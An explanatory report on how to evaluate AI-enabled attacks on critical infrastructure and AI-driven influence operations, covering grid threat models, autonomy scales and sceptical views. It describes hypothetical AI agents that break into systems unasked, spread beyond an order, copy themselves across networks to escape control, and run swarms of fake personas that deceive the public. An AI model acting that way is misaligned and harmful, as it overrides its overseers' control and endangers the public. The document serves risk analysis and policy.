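# Realistic Evaluation of Autonomous AI Threats: Attacks on Critical Infrastructure and Influence Operations

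## Infrastructure attacks, influence operations and what it means to test for them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a human choosing each one. Agents can write code, run commands on other computers and carry on conversations. Two possible uses of them often come up in policy debate. One is an attack on critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure quickly harms many people, such as electricity, water, transport and hospitals. The other is an influence operation, which is a coordinated, usually covert effort to change what a public believes or does.

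Researchers study these threats by writing out scenarios step by step, running agents in simulated networks, testing persuasion on volunteers, and examining records of real attacks and campaigns. Each method measures something narrower than the overall threat. Much of the confusion comes from reading too much into a result, such as treating a model's success on a hacking puzzle as showing that it could black out a city.

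### From the office network to the pump

The United States counts 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, and private companies own and operate most of it. The sectors depend on one another, and above all on electricity. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists telecommunications, finance, health care and transport among the sectors that rely heavily on it.

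Unlike an ordinary business, these services run physical machinery as well as an office. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes, as distinct from the office IT that handles email, invoices and customer records. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves, so anyone who controls the PLC controls that equipment. At a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level, and the PLC continually compares the measurement with the level an engineer has set and starts or stops the pump accordingly.

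*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes how OT differs from office IT. An office can reboot a misbehaving server, while a plant may have to schedule any outage days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, but OT often stays in place for 10 to 15, and some of it lacks encryption, error logs or even password protection. Security updates arrive late because both the vendor and the plant have to test them first. Older OT was isolated, but operators have since connected much of it to corporate networks.

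This makes OT easy to attack in one sense, but Stouffer and colleagues also describe protections that an office does not have. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically run a safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. This system is often separate from the ordinary controls, though some newer designs connect the two. A well-designed plant can also fall back from full automation to manual operation. Because of these protections, compromising a PLC does not necessarily cause a flood or a blackout.

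Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, split an attack on an industrial plant into an intrusion stage and an attack stage. In the intrusion stage, the attackers choose a target, get into its network, secure their access and gather information about the plant. This looks much like ordinary espionage, and often it is nothing more. In the attack stage, they have to develop an attack tailored to that plant and test it on similar or identical equipment before using it. This preparation can take a long time.

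The attack stage is hard because attackers who want to cause a chosen kind of damage need to understand the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the safety design, which has little to do with breaking into computers. Assante and Lee judge that disrupting the controls is significantly easier than manipulating the process in a designed way. They also note that attackers can skip the intrusion stage when someone has connected equipment straight to the internet, and that an intruder who only meant to look around may knock delicate devices offline. An AI agent in a control network could presumably do the same by accident, without anyone having planned an attack.

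Their scheme is more than ten years old and assumes that people supply the expertise about pumps and turbines. Evaluations should use industrial equipment to measure how much of that expertise a model can supply. The scheme's division between intrusion and attack is still useful, because an agent that has broken into a utility's office network has completed much of the intrusion but hasn't started the attack.

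### The parts of an influence operation

Definitions of influence operations vary in breadth. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* defines them as "organized attempts to affect an audience or an outcome toward a specific aim", which covers advertisers and celebrities as well as governments. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) limits the term to efforts by threat actors to sway public opinion and manipulate decision-making. Concerns about AI are mostly about this narrower kind, whose operators usually hide their identities.

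An influence operation needs content, such as posts, images, videos, comments or chat replies, and accounts to publish it. It also needs a way to reach an audience, through followers, advertising or a platform's recommendations. If the operation works, it changes what that audience believes or does. The deception often lies in the accounts. MindaNews, a Philippine news service, cites the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for networks of accounts, pages and groups that rely centrally on fake accounts.

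AI lowers the cost of some of these parts more than others. A language model makes content almost free and can also run the accounts. An AI swarm (many AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt toward a shared aim) would let one operator act something like a crowd. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. A tool that halves the cost of writing may barely change the cost of finding readers. Writing the posts is a necessary step that falls some way short of the goal, much like breaking into the office network in a sabotage attack.

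The effects of influence operations are the hardest part to establish. Persuasion experiments generally ask people how far they agree with a statement, have them read AI-written text or talk with a chatbot, and then ask again. A shift in the answer is a real effect on a stated opinion, but outside the laboratory, as the same survey notes, people meet competing views, and changing their minds can have downsides. People also disagree about which influence is harmful. Many experts reserve "manipulation" for influence without the target's full awareness, and contrast it with rational persuasion, where honest arguments lead people to a belief they would endorse. A measured change in attitude does not show which of these produced it.

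### How much the AI does by itself

Autonomy is the share of an operation's decisions and actions that the AI takes without human direction. It is a scale, and three points on it matter most:

- The AI advises. It explains an error message or drafts a post, and a person carries out everything of consequence.
- The AI executes under supervision. It runs the commands or the accounts, while a person sets the target, checks in from time to time and can call a halt.
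- The AI chooses its own targets. It decides which utility to attack or which public to work on, and proceeds.

Published scales make finer distinctions. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) uses five levels, from an agent that only recommends to one that sets up lasting services and alters how other agents receive authority. It also warns against relying on a single number, since autonomy has at least five dimensions: how long the tasks last, how many kinds of action the agent can take, how open its environment is, how much authority people have delegated to it, and whether it can create further agents. For example, an agent left alone for three days inside a sealed test network is highly autonomous in how long it works, but barely autonomous in other respects, such as the openness of its environment.

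Autonomy is also different from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and ranks agents by the user's role, from operator (least autonomous) to observer (most autonomous). By this definition, a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on simple tasks. A criminal group may keep a person in charge of an attack because it wants control, so low autonomy in a recorded attack does not prove that the model was incapable of more.

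Automation is also different from autonomy. A fixed script can attack thousands of machines with no one operating it, but it makes no decisions. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) complained that the security industry confuses the two, and placed the "autonomous" hacking tools of mid-2025 at levels 3 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, because people still reviewed unusual cases and made the strategic decisions. Tools have advanced since then, but the label "agent" is still a poor guide to a tool's autonomy, since most AI agents are not fully autonomous (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026).

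Autonomy also differs from uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with AI than with the other tools available. The 2025–2026 breach of nine Mexican government agencies, as described in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, involved large uplift but little autonomy. A single capable operator used commercial AI models to achieve far more than was possible without them, but directed every stage of the intrusion. Conversely, an agent that posts propaganda unaided for months is highly autonomous, but it provides no uplift if it does no better than a simple script.

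The threats discussed so far involve a person who intends harm. An agent may also do harm that nobody requested, for instance by breaking into a system because that looked like the quickest way to finish a harmless task. Propensity is how often a model takes a harmful action unasked, while capability is whether it can take that action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates the two in its discussion of AI systems escaping human control, which would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity.

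The distinction determines what counts as evidence. If an evaluator tells a model to break into a test network and it succeeds, the result is evidence of what a criminal could do with the model, but not of what the model would do if told to tidy up a database. Some cases involve both misuse and autonomous action. For example, if a person orders an attack on one company and the agent spreads from there into a hospital, the person has misused the agent and the agent has also gone beyond the order.

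### The chain from capability to harm

To say that AI could cut off a city's water, or swing an election, is to make five claims in a row:

1. Capability: the AI can carry out the steps, or enough of them to matter.
2. Access: the attacker has the model and the money to run it, and can reach the target. For an agent acting unasked, someone has given it the tools and connections it would need.
3. Intent or propensity: a person wants to do it, or the model does it unasked.
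4. Success against defences: the attempt gets past security staff, safety systems, platform moderators or plain public indifference.
5. Scale of harm: what follows is large and lasting enough to deserve the alarm.

For a single attempt, the probability of success is a product, with each link conditional on the ones before it:

P(success) = P(capability) × P(access | capability) × P(intent | capability, access) × P(getting past defences | capability, access, intent)

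The expected harm is that figure times the average damage of a successful attempt. If each of the four probabilities were one half, the attempt would succeed about 6% of the time. Multiplying probabilities this way can mislead, because it makes almost any attack look unlikely and attackers try more than once. In an invented example, an agent has a 1% chance of success against any one utility and tries 300 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real utilities share vendors and weaknesses, so successes would tend to cluster, which makes it more likely that every attempt fails but also makes the bad outcomes worse. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that attackers need only one exploitable weakness, while defenders have to secure everything.

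Different kinds of evidence apply to different links. A threat model is a written account of who could cause a harm, the steps they would take, and what each step requires. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people can safely try attacks and measure them. The attacks sometimes face active defenders, meaning people or software that watch the network and respond during the attack.

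| Kind of evidence | Links it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | None directly; it states what each link would require | Whether the requirements hold in fact |
| Capture-the-flag task | Capability, one skill at a time | Whether the skills join up into an attack |
| Cyber range | Capability across many steps; success against defences, if the range has any | Intent, and harm to a physical service |
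| Test on industrial equipment | Capability in the attack stage | Access to a real plant, and how its operators would respond |
| Propensity test | Propensity | How often such situations arise in ordinary use |
| Persuasion experiment | Capability to shift stated beliefs | Distribution, rival messages, later behaviour |
| Record of a real attack or campaign | Every link that held, in that one case | Cases nobody detected, and what the attackers would have managed without AI |

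These tests measure uplift only if they include a comparison, such as a second group that attempts the same task with ordinary tools. The easier tests are also more common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most evaluations of AI hacking as of February 2026 tested isolated skills rather than a full attack from start to finish.

Field records describe real attackers and victims, but they are limited to what investigators know how to record. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Every observation fitted a category, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI running a whole attack or deciding during an attack where to go next. A tally based on it can therefore count what happened without showing how autonomous the attacker was.

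### What makes a test realistic

A realistic evaluation resembles the real case in its target, defences, available resources, attacker skill and measured outcome. The target might be a small network built for the test or a large one with old equipment and irrelevant machines. In a persuasion study, the target might be a volunteer paid to read to the end or someone scrolling past on a phone. Defences include people who detect and stop intrusions and, for influence operations, platforms that remove fake accounts.

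Resources are time, money, computing power, information and the number of attempts. A test that stops an agent after a few dollars' worth of computing gives little evidence of what a government with a large budget could do. A test that gives the agent more information than an attacker would have overstates the threat. The same international survey found that results from tests where models analyse a program's source code do not reliably carry over to settings where attackers cannot see the code. Skill matters because an expert who sets up the agent and helps it when it gets stuck contributes part of the result, which a novice could not do. The outcome matters because retrieving a hidden file does not show that an agent could cut off a water supply for a day, and moving people a few points on an agreement scale does not show that their votes would change.

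Evaluators cannot cut off a city's power to test a model, and covertly manipulating real voters for research raises ethical objections, so every test gives up some realism. Evaluators differ in which parts they give up. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI-enabled cyber capabilities, so two groups can report very different success rates for the same model even if neither has made a mistake.

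## The scenarios in policy debate and who holds them

A test is realistic only relative to a scenario, and the people who warn about AI attacks have very different scenarios in mind. Some imagine software that escapes military control and spreads permanently through the internet. Others expect a few months of serious disruption at hospitals and water companies. For influence operations, much of the worry is now about large numbers of fake personas that appear to agree with one another.

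### A military agent that copies itself

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe a route to catastrophe that needs no superintelligence. A MAICA is a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a military. They think AI safety researchers have described loss of control too vaguely for anyone to act on, and that military ethicists have concentrated on armed robots, which stop when the fuel or ammunition runs out. Software has no such limit. Their argument has four steps:

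1. Feasibility: the Cyber Kill Chain, a model of cyberattacks from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. For six of them, AI tools can already do the work alone or nearly so. What remains is to join the tools together and have an agent direct the whole operation.
2. Motive: states already threaten critical infrastructure to coerce one another. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want an automated system that retaliates after an enemy has destroyed its government. Rivalry pushes states to deploy such systems before testing them fully.
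3. Persistence: an agent could copy itself across many networks and spread parts of its model over many machines, so that the surviving parts restore whatever defenders remove.
4. Loss of control: the agent escapes during development, or a deployment goes wrong. It then attacks power, water and fuel supplies, and defenders can never be sure that they have found every copy.

Dubber and Lazar acknowledge gaps in the first step. They know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed a MAICA, and they call autonomous decision-making inside the target network the weakest link. They also concede that success on capture-the-flag tasks does not reflect the messiness of real networks. A later incident gives their scenario some support. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging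 wider defensive AI access*, OpenAI concluded that capable agents can get into other organisations' systems without human direction.

But breaking into a technology company's systems is different from stopping a water supply. Dubber and Lazar's worked example has the same limitation, since its agent deletes a country's electoral records shortly before a vote. That would be a serious attack, but it happens entirely on office computers and needs none of the plant-specific engineering that Assante and Lee consider the hard part of industrial sabotage.

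The argument depends most on the third step, because persistence separates a MAICA from ordinary malware. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model spread over distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, but they regard these as engineering problems that well-funded states could solve within a few years. They respond to the objection that defenders would notice such large files moving around by citing thefts of hundreds of gigabytes from companies such as Anthem and AT&T that were not detected promptly. These thefts are better evidence that a model could be copied unnoticed than that it could run unnoticed, because a working model keeps using computing power that somebody pays for and may miss after the copying ends.

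Dubber and Lazar think an unsupervised agent of this kind would be less brittle on a computer network than on a battlefield, because network traffic follows published rules and carries its own labels. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. Those cases show that uncontrolled code can be very costly, but not that it can survive indefinitely. Dubber and Lazar also expect states to cheat on an international ban, because inspecting a secret cyber weapon would ruin it and code leaks far more easily than uranium.

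Researchers can test whether an agent completes a whole operation against active defenders, copies itself to new machines and keeps working there, and turns access into physical disruption. They would find it much harder to test whether defenders around the world could remove it. The claim about what states will want to build is for intelligence agencies and historians to assess.

### The blackout and the closing window

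Andrew Faulhaber's commentary for CSIS opens with a scenario in which power fails across the United States in 2030. People cannot withdraw money, flights are grounded, and hospitals have limited backup power. Nobody knows who attacked or why. Faulhaber considers this plausible because of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. In tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Faulhaber thinks AI may also let terrorist groups and individuals carry out large attacks.

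Causing that blackout would be much harder than solving those puzzles, because it would require simultaneous success against many separately run systems. The continental United States alone has over 7,000 power plants on three grids. Faulhaber's recommendations would help after any large attack, so they depend less on the scenario than his opening suggests. CISA, the civilian agency that would coordinate the response, has no clear power to direct other departments. He would give it more authority, and a physical operations centre because an attack could disrupt officials' usual communications. He also wants joint exercises with the companies that own the infrastructure, and freer sharing of threat information.

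The warning with the most signatures, an open letter titled *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, makes smaller claims. OpenAI, which hosts the letter, issued it on 27 August 2026 with Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised its message as a warning that only months remain to prepare. The signatories predict that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and they name hospitals, water treatment plants and the internet's own infrastructure as at risk. They do not predict a national blackout, a death toll or an attack without human direction. They also believe that AI gives defenders a chance to fix weaknesses that have built up over years, if they act quickly.

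The letter's signatories ask governments to pay for defending essential services that lack staff or money, and ask AI companies to supply models, funding and hands-on help. They set no deadlines. Many of the signatories OpenAI lists sell AI models or security products, so they stand to gain from the response they propose. The list includes banks and telecoms companies, but no hospital, water company or electricity utility. But governments had already made a similar case. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that new models were "fundamentally transforming both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", according to the German broadcaster DW.

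This prediction has a rough date, and a sharp rise in attacks on hospitals and utilities would support it, but the signatories did not say how small a rise would refute it. Investigators would also have to work out which of the attacks used AI.

### Swarms that fake a majority

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, presents the influence scenario. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. They define a malicious AI swarm by the lasting identities, coordination and adaptation already described, plus memory, varied tone and content, minimal human oversight and the ability to work across several platforms.

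Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated a message until a platform's algorithm picked it up, and the repetition exposed them. A swarm of AI personas would vary its language and posting times, learn which communities to join, and test many versions of a message to see which works. It could also stay in those communities for years. Schroeder and colleagues think one operator could run thousands of these personas.

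The mechanism they stress most is false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and that is reasonable when the others have made up their own minds. If one operator controls a hundred apparently independent voices, readers count one opinion a hundred times. The swarm therefore does not need better arguments than a human propagandist. Schroeder and colleagues describe several other routes to harm, and each would leave different evidence:

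| Route to harm | What the swarm does | What researchers would need to find |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Backs the same view from many communities at once | People move toward the apparent majority and stay there |
| Separate realities | Tells each community a different misleading story | Targeted communities drift apart faster than similar ones |
| Polluted training data | Fills the web with invented text that AI developers collect | New models repeat the inventions |
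| Harassment | Directs tailored abuse at a politician or journalist | Targets withdraw from public life |
| General distrust | Makes people suspect that everyone online is fake | People stop taking part, or move to private groups |
| Weakened institutions | Spreads doubt about courts and election officials | The public accepts postponed elections or rejected results |

Persuasion experiments are relevant mainly to the first two routes and the last. Harassment can succeed without changing anyone's mind, and general distrust may grow even if a platform exposes the swarm, so some operators might welcome exposure. Schroeder and colleagues think the pollution of training data has already begun. Their example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them.

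Schroeder and colleagues call these routes conditional claims, and they expect platform design, advertising markets and journalism to affect how much harm follows. They cite laboratory studies in which AI shifted deeply held beliefs, and deepfakes from the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. This evidence covers parts of a swarm, but it doesn't show thousands of agents running a long campaign with little supervision.

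It may be hard to find out whether anyone has deployed a malicious AI swarm. In an interview for SINTEF's *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms* (2026), Schroeder said that the major platforms have closed the data connections that researchers used to study them. The lack of a confirmed swarm is therefore weak evidence that none exists, but the people who warn about swarms also lack the data that could prove them right.

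### The case for expecting less

The sceptics disagree with one another about as much as with the people above. Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, doubts that AI attacks will be new more than she doubts that they will be dangerous. In *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026), for which Axios interviewed her and six other former officials and security experts, she expects "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy". She thinks attackers will exploit the same insecure software as before and trick organisations' own AI systems into doing harm. Anthropic's tally of malicious activity, described earlier, fits her view of the tactics but can't be used to judge her claim about autonomy.

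Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would hit a few targets or a single industry, because using the best weapons on everything would waste them. This contradicts the CSIS scenario, but Mandia's list of likely targets begins with utilities, and he can imagine blackouts in several cities. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, worried that a less capable group could lose control of its agents, which would then hit a poorly protected sector such as water or food. His scenario is a milder version of the one Dubber and Lazar fear, and it doesn't involve the military or indestructible software.

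John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI was less worried. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, he pointed out that NotPetya, perhaps the costliest cyberattack in history, did $10 billion of damage, and that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. He thought breaking into the most secure systems required something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In the same article, the security technologist Bruce Schneier said of early attempts to have an AI break into a network, "They're not zero, but they're not great." Juraj Jánošík of the security company ESET thought AI was far from acting without a person to give it a purpose.

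They were speaking in about autumn 2025, before the Mythos score and the attack on Hugging Face, and the results of 2026 have made much of what they said about capability out of date. Halstead's point about damage has held up better because it depends on what attacks have cost, not on what models can do. But past costs are a good guide only if future attackers resemble past ones. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, made this objection in Transformer, arguing that nobody has a record of how systems like these behave, so people may feel safer than they are. Schneier's longer-term argument also doesn't depend on models being weak. He expected defenders to win in the long run because, although both sides can use AI to find flaws, defenders can then fix them. He called the period before that "kind of scary".

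In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that training models to refuse harmful requests will never be a sufficient defence. A model asked for a persuasive email does not have the information to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows the rest of the plan. The main protections therefore have to be elsewhere, in email filters, safer browsers and hardened infrastructure. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero and that research could settle it. They also expect organisations to try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones.

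Narayanan and Kapoor expressly exclude military AI, so none of this answers Dubber and Lazar. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they also acknowledge that the slow adoption of AI by ordinary organisations doesn't protect anyone from criminals, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. Both pairs recommend some of the same measures, such as stronger defences for infrastructure and plans for recovering from an attack, but they disagree about access to AI. Dubber and Lazar would have researchers withhold some models and code. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions gain a few months at most, because freely downloadable models soon catch up, and would give governments lasting power over what people may publish.

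Their critics think they are too confident that people can control AI. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the idea that people can keep advanced AI safe by controlling it without also aligning its goals. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events are refuting their predictions about persuasion.

For influence operations, the fullest sceptical case is that of Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*. They take up three common fears:

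- More misinformation: false stories are already plentiful and free, yet most people see few of them. A small group of very active users consumes most of the supply, and these people seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. More supply does not create more demand.
- Better misinformation: AI improves reliable news as well. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much to tip the balance.
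- Personalised misinformation: reaching readers still costs as much as before, and studies of targeted political messages mostly find small effects.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the 2024 elections proved them right, because the predicted wave of AI manipulation did not decide any national election. They also cite research from before generative AI. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. An eight-month online campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout.

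These findings are strong for advertisements and posts from strangers, but they apply less well to an account that has belonged to someone's online community for two years. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them. It is now close to the centre of the swarm scenario, and Simon and Altay devoted a section to relationships between people and AI in 2025. Their evidence also comes mostly from democracies, and they acknowledged in 2023 that AI might do more damage in poorer countries with weaker news media.

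Both sides even use similar history. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a covert campaign on Twitter around the 2016 US election. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. For a sceptic, this is one more example of how hard people are to persuade. Schroeder and colleagues think it shows the limits of an operation that depended on paid staff and crude scripts, and that AI could remove those limits. Comparing human-run and AI-run campaigns with the same reach would help to decide between these views.

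An average can also hide the cases that matter. In June 2020, villagers in Huancavelica, Peru, who had hinted that 5G antennas were spreading COVID, kidnapped eight technicians who had come to maintain a telecommunications antenna. People elsewhere set fire to antennas. In SINTEF's interview, Schroeder, who studied how the theory spread on Twitter, uses the case as an example of disinformation with physical consequences. It involved no AI swarm, but for the telecoms companies it was an attack on critical infrastructure, and a survey of average opinion could easily have missed it.

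### Where laws and laboratories draw the line

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Dubber and Lazar mean something far larger by a catastrophe, since they adopt a scale on which the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is near the bottom. Some attacks have already exceeded the law's threshold. NotPetya, which Halstead used to show that cyberattacks are not world-changing, did ten times the $1 billion in damage set by the law.

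SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That clause would not cover a criminal who directs an AI at every stage, as the attacker did in the Mexican breach, however much damage resulted. The law also has no category for manipulation, and a swarm that changed the result of an election might injure nobody and destroy no property. By contrast, developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, agree to assess the risks of both cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

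AI companies base their thresholds on what a model can do, because they have to decide whether to release it before any harm has occurred. The leading companies all treat hacking as a severe risk, but in 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In April, OpenAI removed it from the categories tracked in its Preparedness Framework and left it to the company's rules on model behaviour and product use. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, to cover models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Companies that share Simon and Altay's view of persuasion have little reason to hold back a model for being convincing, but any company that takes the swarm scenario seriously needs to know how convincing its model is before strangers can run thousands of copies.

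## Threat models worked out on paper

A threshold such as SB 53's $1 billion defines only how much harm counts as catastrophic. Before anyone runs a test, researchers use threat models to work out on paper what an attacker would have to do to cause that much harm, and whether AI would help.

### Working back from a fixed harm

The modeller first picks a harm, such as $100 billion in economic damage, and works out how many people would have to lose a service, and for how long, to cause it. The modeller then lists everything attackers would need to cause that disruption, including skills, staff, money and access. Finally, the modeller asks which of these AI could supply and which the attackers would still have to find elsewhere.

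Researchers can also start from how AI is used and work forwards to the harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) traces a terrorist attack on infrastructure from use to initial harm to impact. AI helps a small group with its hacking, the attack takes a service offline, and the damage "could lead to enormous loss of life". Each step is plausible, but the model doesn't specify the size of the outage, which could last two hours or two weeks. A modeller who starts from the harm has to specify this.

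Security specialists generally use "threat model" to mean a description of the adversaries, attack paths and defences relevant to one target. Halstead and Righetti (2026) explain in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that in AI policy the term also covers how large or likely the harm might be. They argue that few such threat models exist for AI and hacking. Without them, a company cannot tell whether a low score on a hacking test means its AI model is safe or a high score means it is too dangerous to release.

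### A week without power for 100 million people

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) applied this method to an attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage, the level OpenAI uses to decide which capabilities to track. GovAI estimates that to cause that much damage, an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

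The 2015 attack on Ukraine gives a way to check that comparison. It was the first publicly confirmed cyberattack to cause a power cut. On 23 December 2015, Russian state hackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies for between one and six hours, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of university lecture notes. Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, from a company that specialises in industrial security, also puts the restoration of power at six hours. Multiplying the number affected by the length of the outage gives:

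- GovAI's scenario: 100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days
- Ukraine, 2015: 225,000 customers × 6 hours (a quarter of a day) = about 56,000 customer-days
- Ratio: about 12,000 to 1

The Ukrainian figure is rough because it counts customers, meaning accounts with an electricity company, and one account may serve a family or a whole factory. Writers often confuse customers with people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), for example, says the attack left "over 200,000 people" without power. If each account served 2.5 people, the ratio would fall to about 5,000. But six hours was the longest outage, and if the average was three hours, the ratio would double to about 10,000. The two corrections roughly cancel out, so GovAI's figure of four orders of magnitude is still about right.

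Ukraine may no longer be the largest case. The United States cut power in Venezuela on 3 January 2026 by hacking its grid, according to Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026). An attack would have to cut off 7 million people for a full day to bring the ratio down to 100. Ball (2025), testifying to Congress for the centre through which North American electricity companies share threat information, said that nobody had yet attributed any loss of power on the American grid to a cyberattack.

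GovAI analyses two ways to cause a blackout on this scale. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads other parts of the grid until they fail too, and then prevent operators from restoring power. A cascade can spread the effects of a small attack widely, but it doesn't stop operators from restarting the grid. This is a serious obstacle for attackers because damage from cyberattacks is often reversible (Johansmeyer, 2025). In Ukraine, the companies lost their automation for almost a year, according to Dragos, but they restored power the same day.

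Physical force has not made a total blackout easy either. Russia has been trying to destroy Ukraine's electricity infrastructure and intensified its attacks in October 2022. Ukrainian authorities still kept the grid from collapsing entirely, though with some cuts to service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* (2024). This suggests that sustaining a blackout for a week is a separate and difficult task, but it does not prove that an American utility would recover as well from a surprise attack, since Ukraine was already at war.

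### Why coordination is the limit

GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either route. The limiting factor appears to be the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. In an older analysis, the Council on Foreign Relations similarly concluded that a serious attack on the grid would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with a broad range of expertise.

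Attackers have to tailor their work to each plant, as Assante and Lee noted, so success at one utility does not automatically carry over to the next. They would also have to hide their access to the first targets while they prepared the last ones, because a single discovery could alert the other utilities. If the attacks took place weeks apart, they would cause a series of local outages that operators could deal with one at a time.

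Attackers have already automated some of this work without modern AI. Dragos reports that an operation that took 20 people 45 minutes in 2015 took 45 seconds in 2016, because the attackers had turned their expertise into software. This removes most of the labour from the final step, but much less from the months of work needed to get into each company and understand its equipment.

AI agents could take over more of that earlier work. They can already carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's auditing office, GAO. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, raises the possibility of future systems conducting entire attacks at machine speed and scale. So it is only partly reassuring that no single skill is decisive. If the scarce resource is a large, well-organised team, developers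 should test whether a model can act as one. A capture-the-flag task, which tests a single skill, would not detect this. A better test would have agents run many long operations at once, against varied networks, and measure how much human supervision they needed.

### Where to set the alarm

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly measures designed specifically for it, because an AI system that enabled less skilled groups to carry out such an attack would probably also pose more serious risks in other domains. A company deciding when to act would therefore do better to watch for those risks.

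The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack. Outside an active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to deter them, so it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk. This argument is much weaker during a war, when a government may already have accepted the consequences of escalation. It is also harder to apply to states just below the top tier, where Halstead and Righetti put North Korea and Iran, because AI might give them an ability they lack without making them any less willing to use it.

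GovAI suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold, because attacks of that size appear qualitatively easier. The larger scenario implies a cost of about $140 per person per day. At that rate, $10 billion is 70 million person-days, or 10 million people without power for a week, which is still more than 1,000 times the Ukrainian outage. The true cost probably does not rise in proportion to an outage's length, since a hospital with two days of generator fuel is in far more trouble on the third day than on the first.

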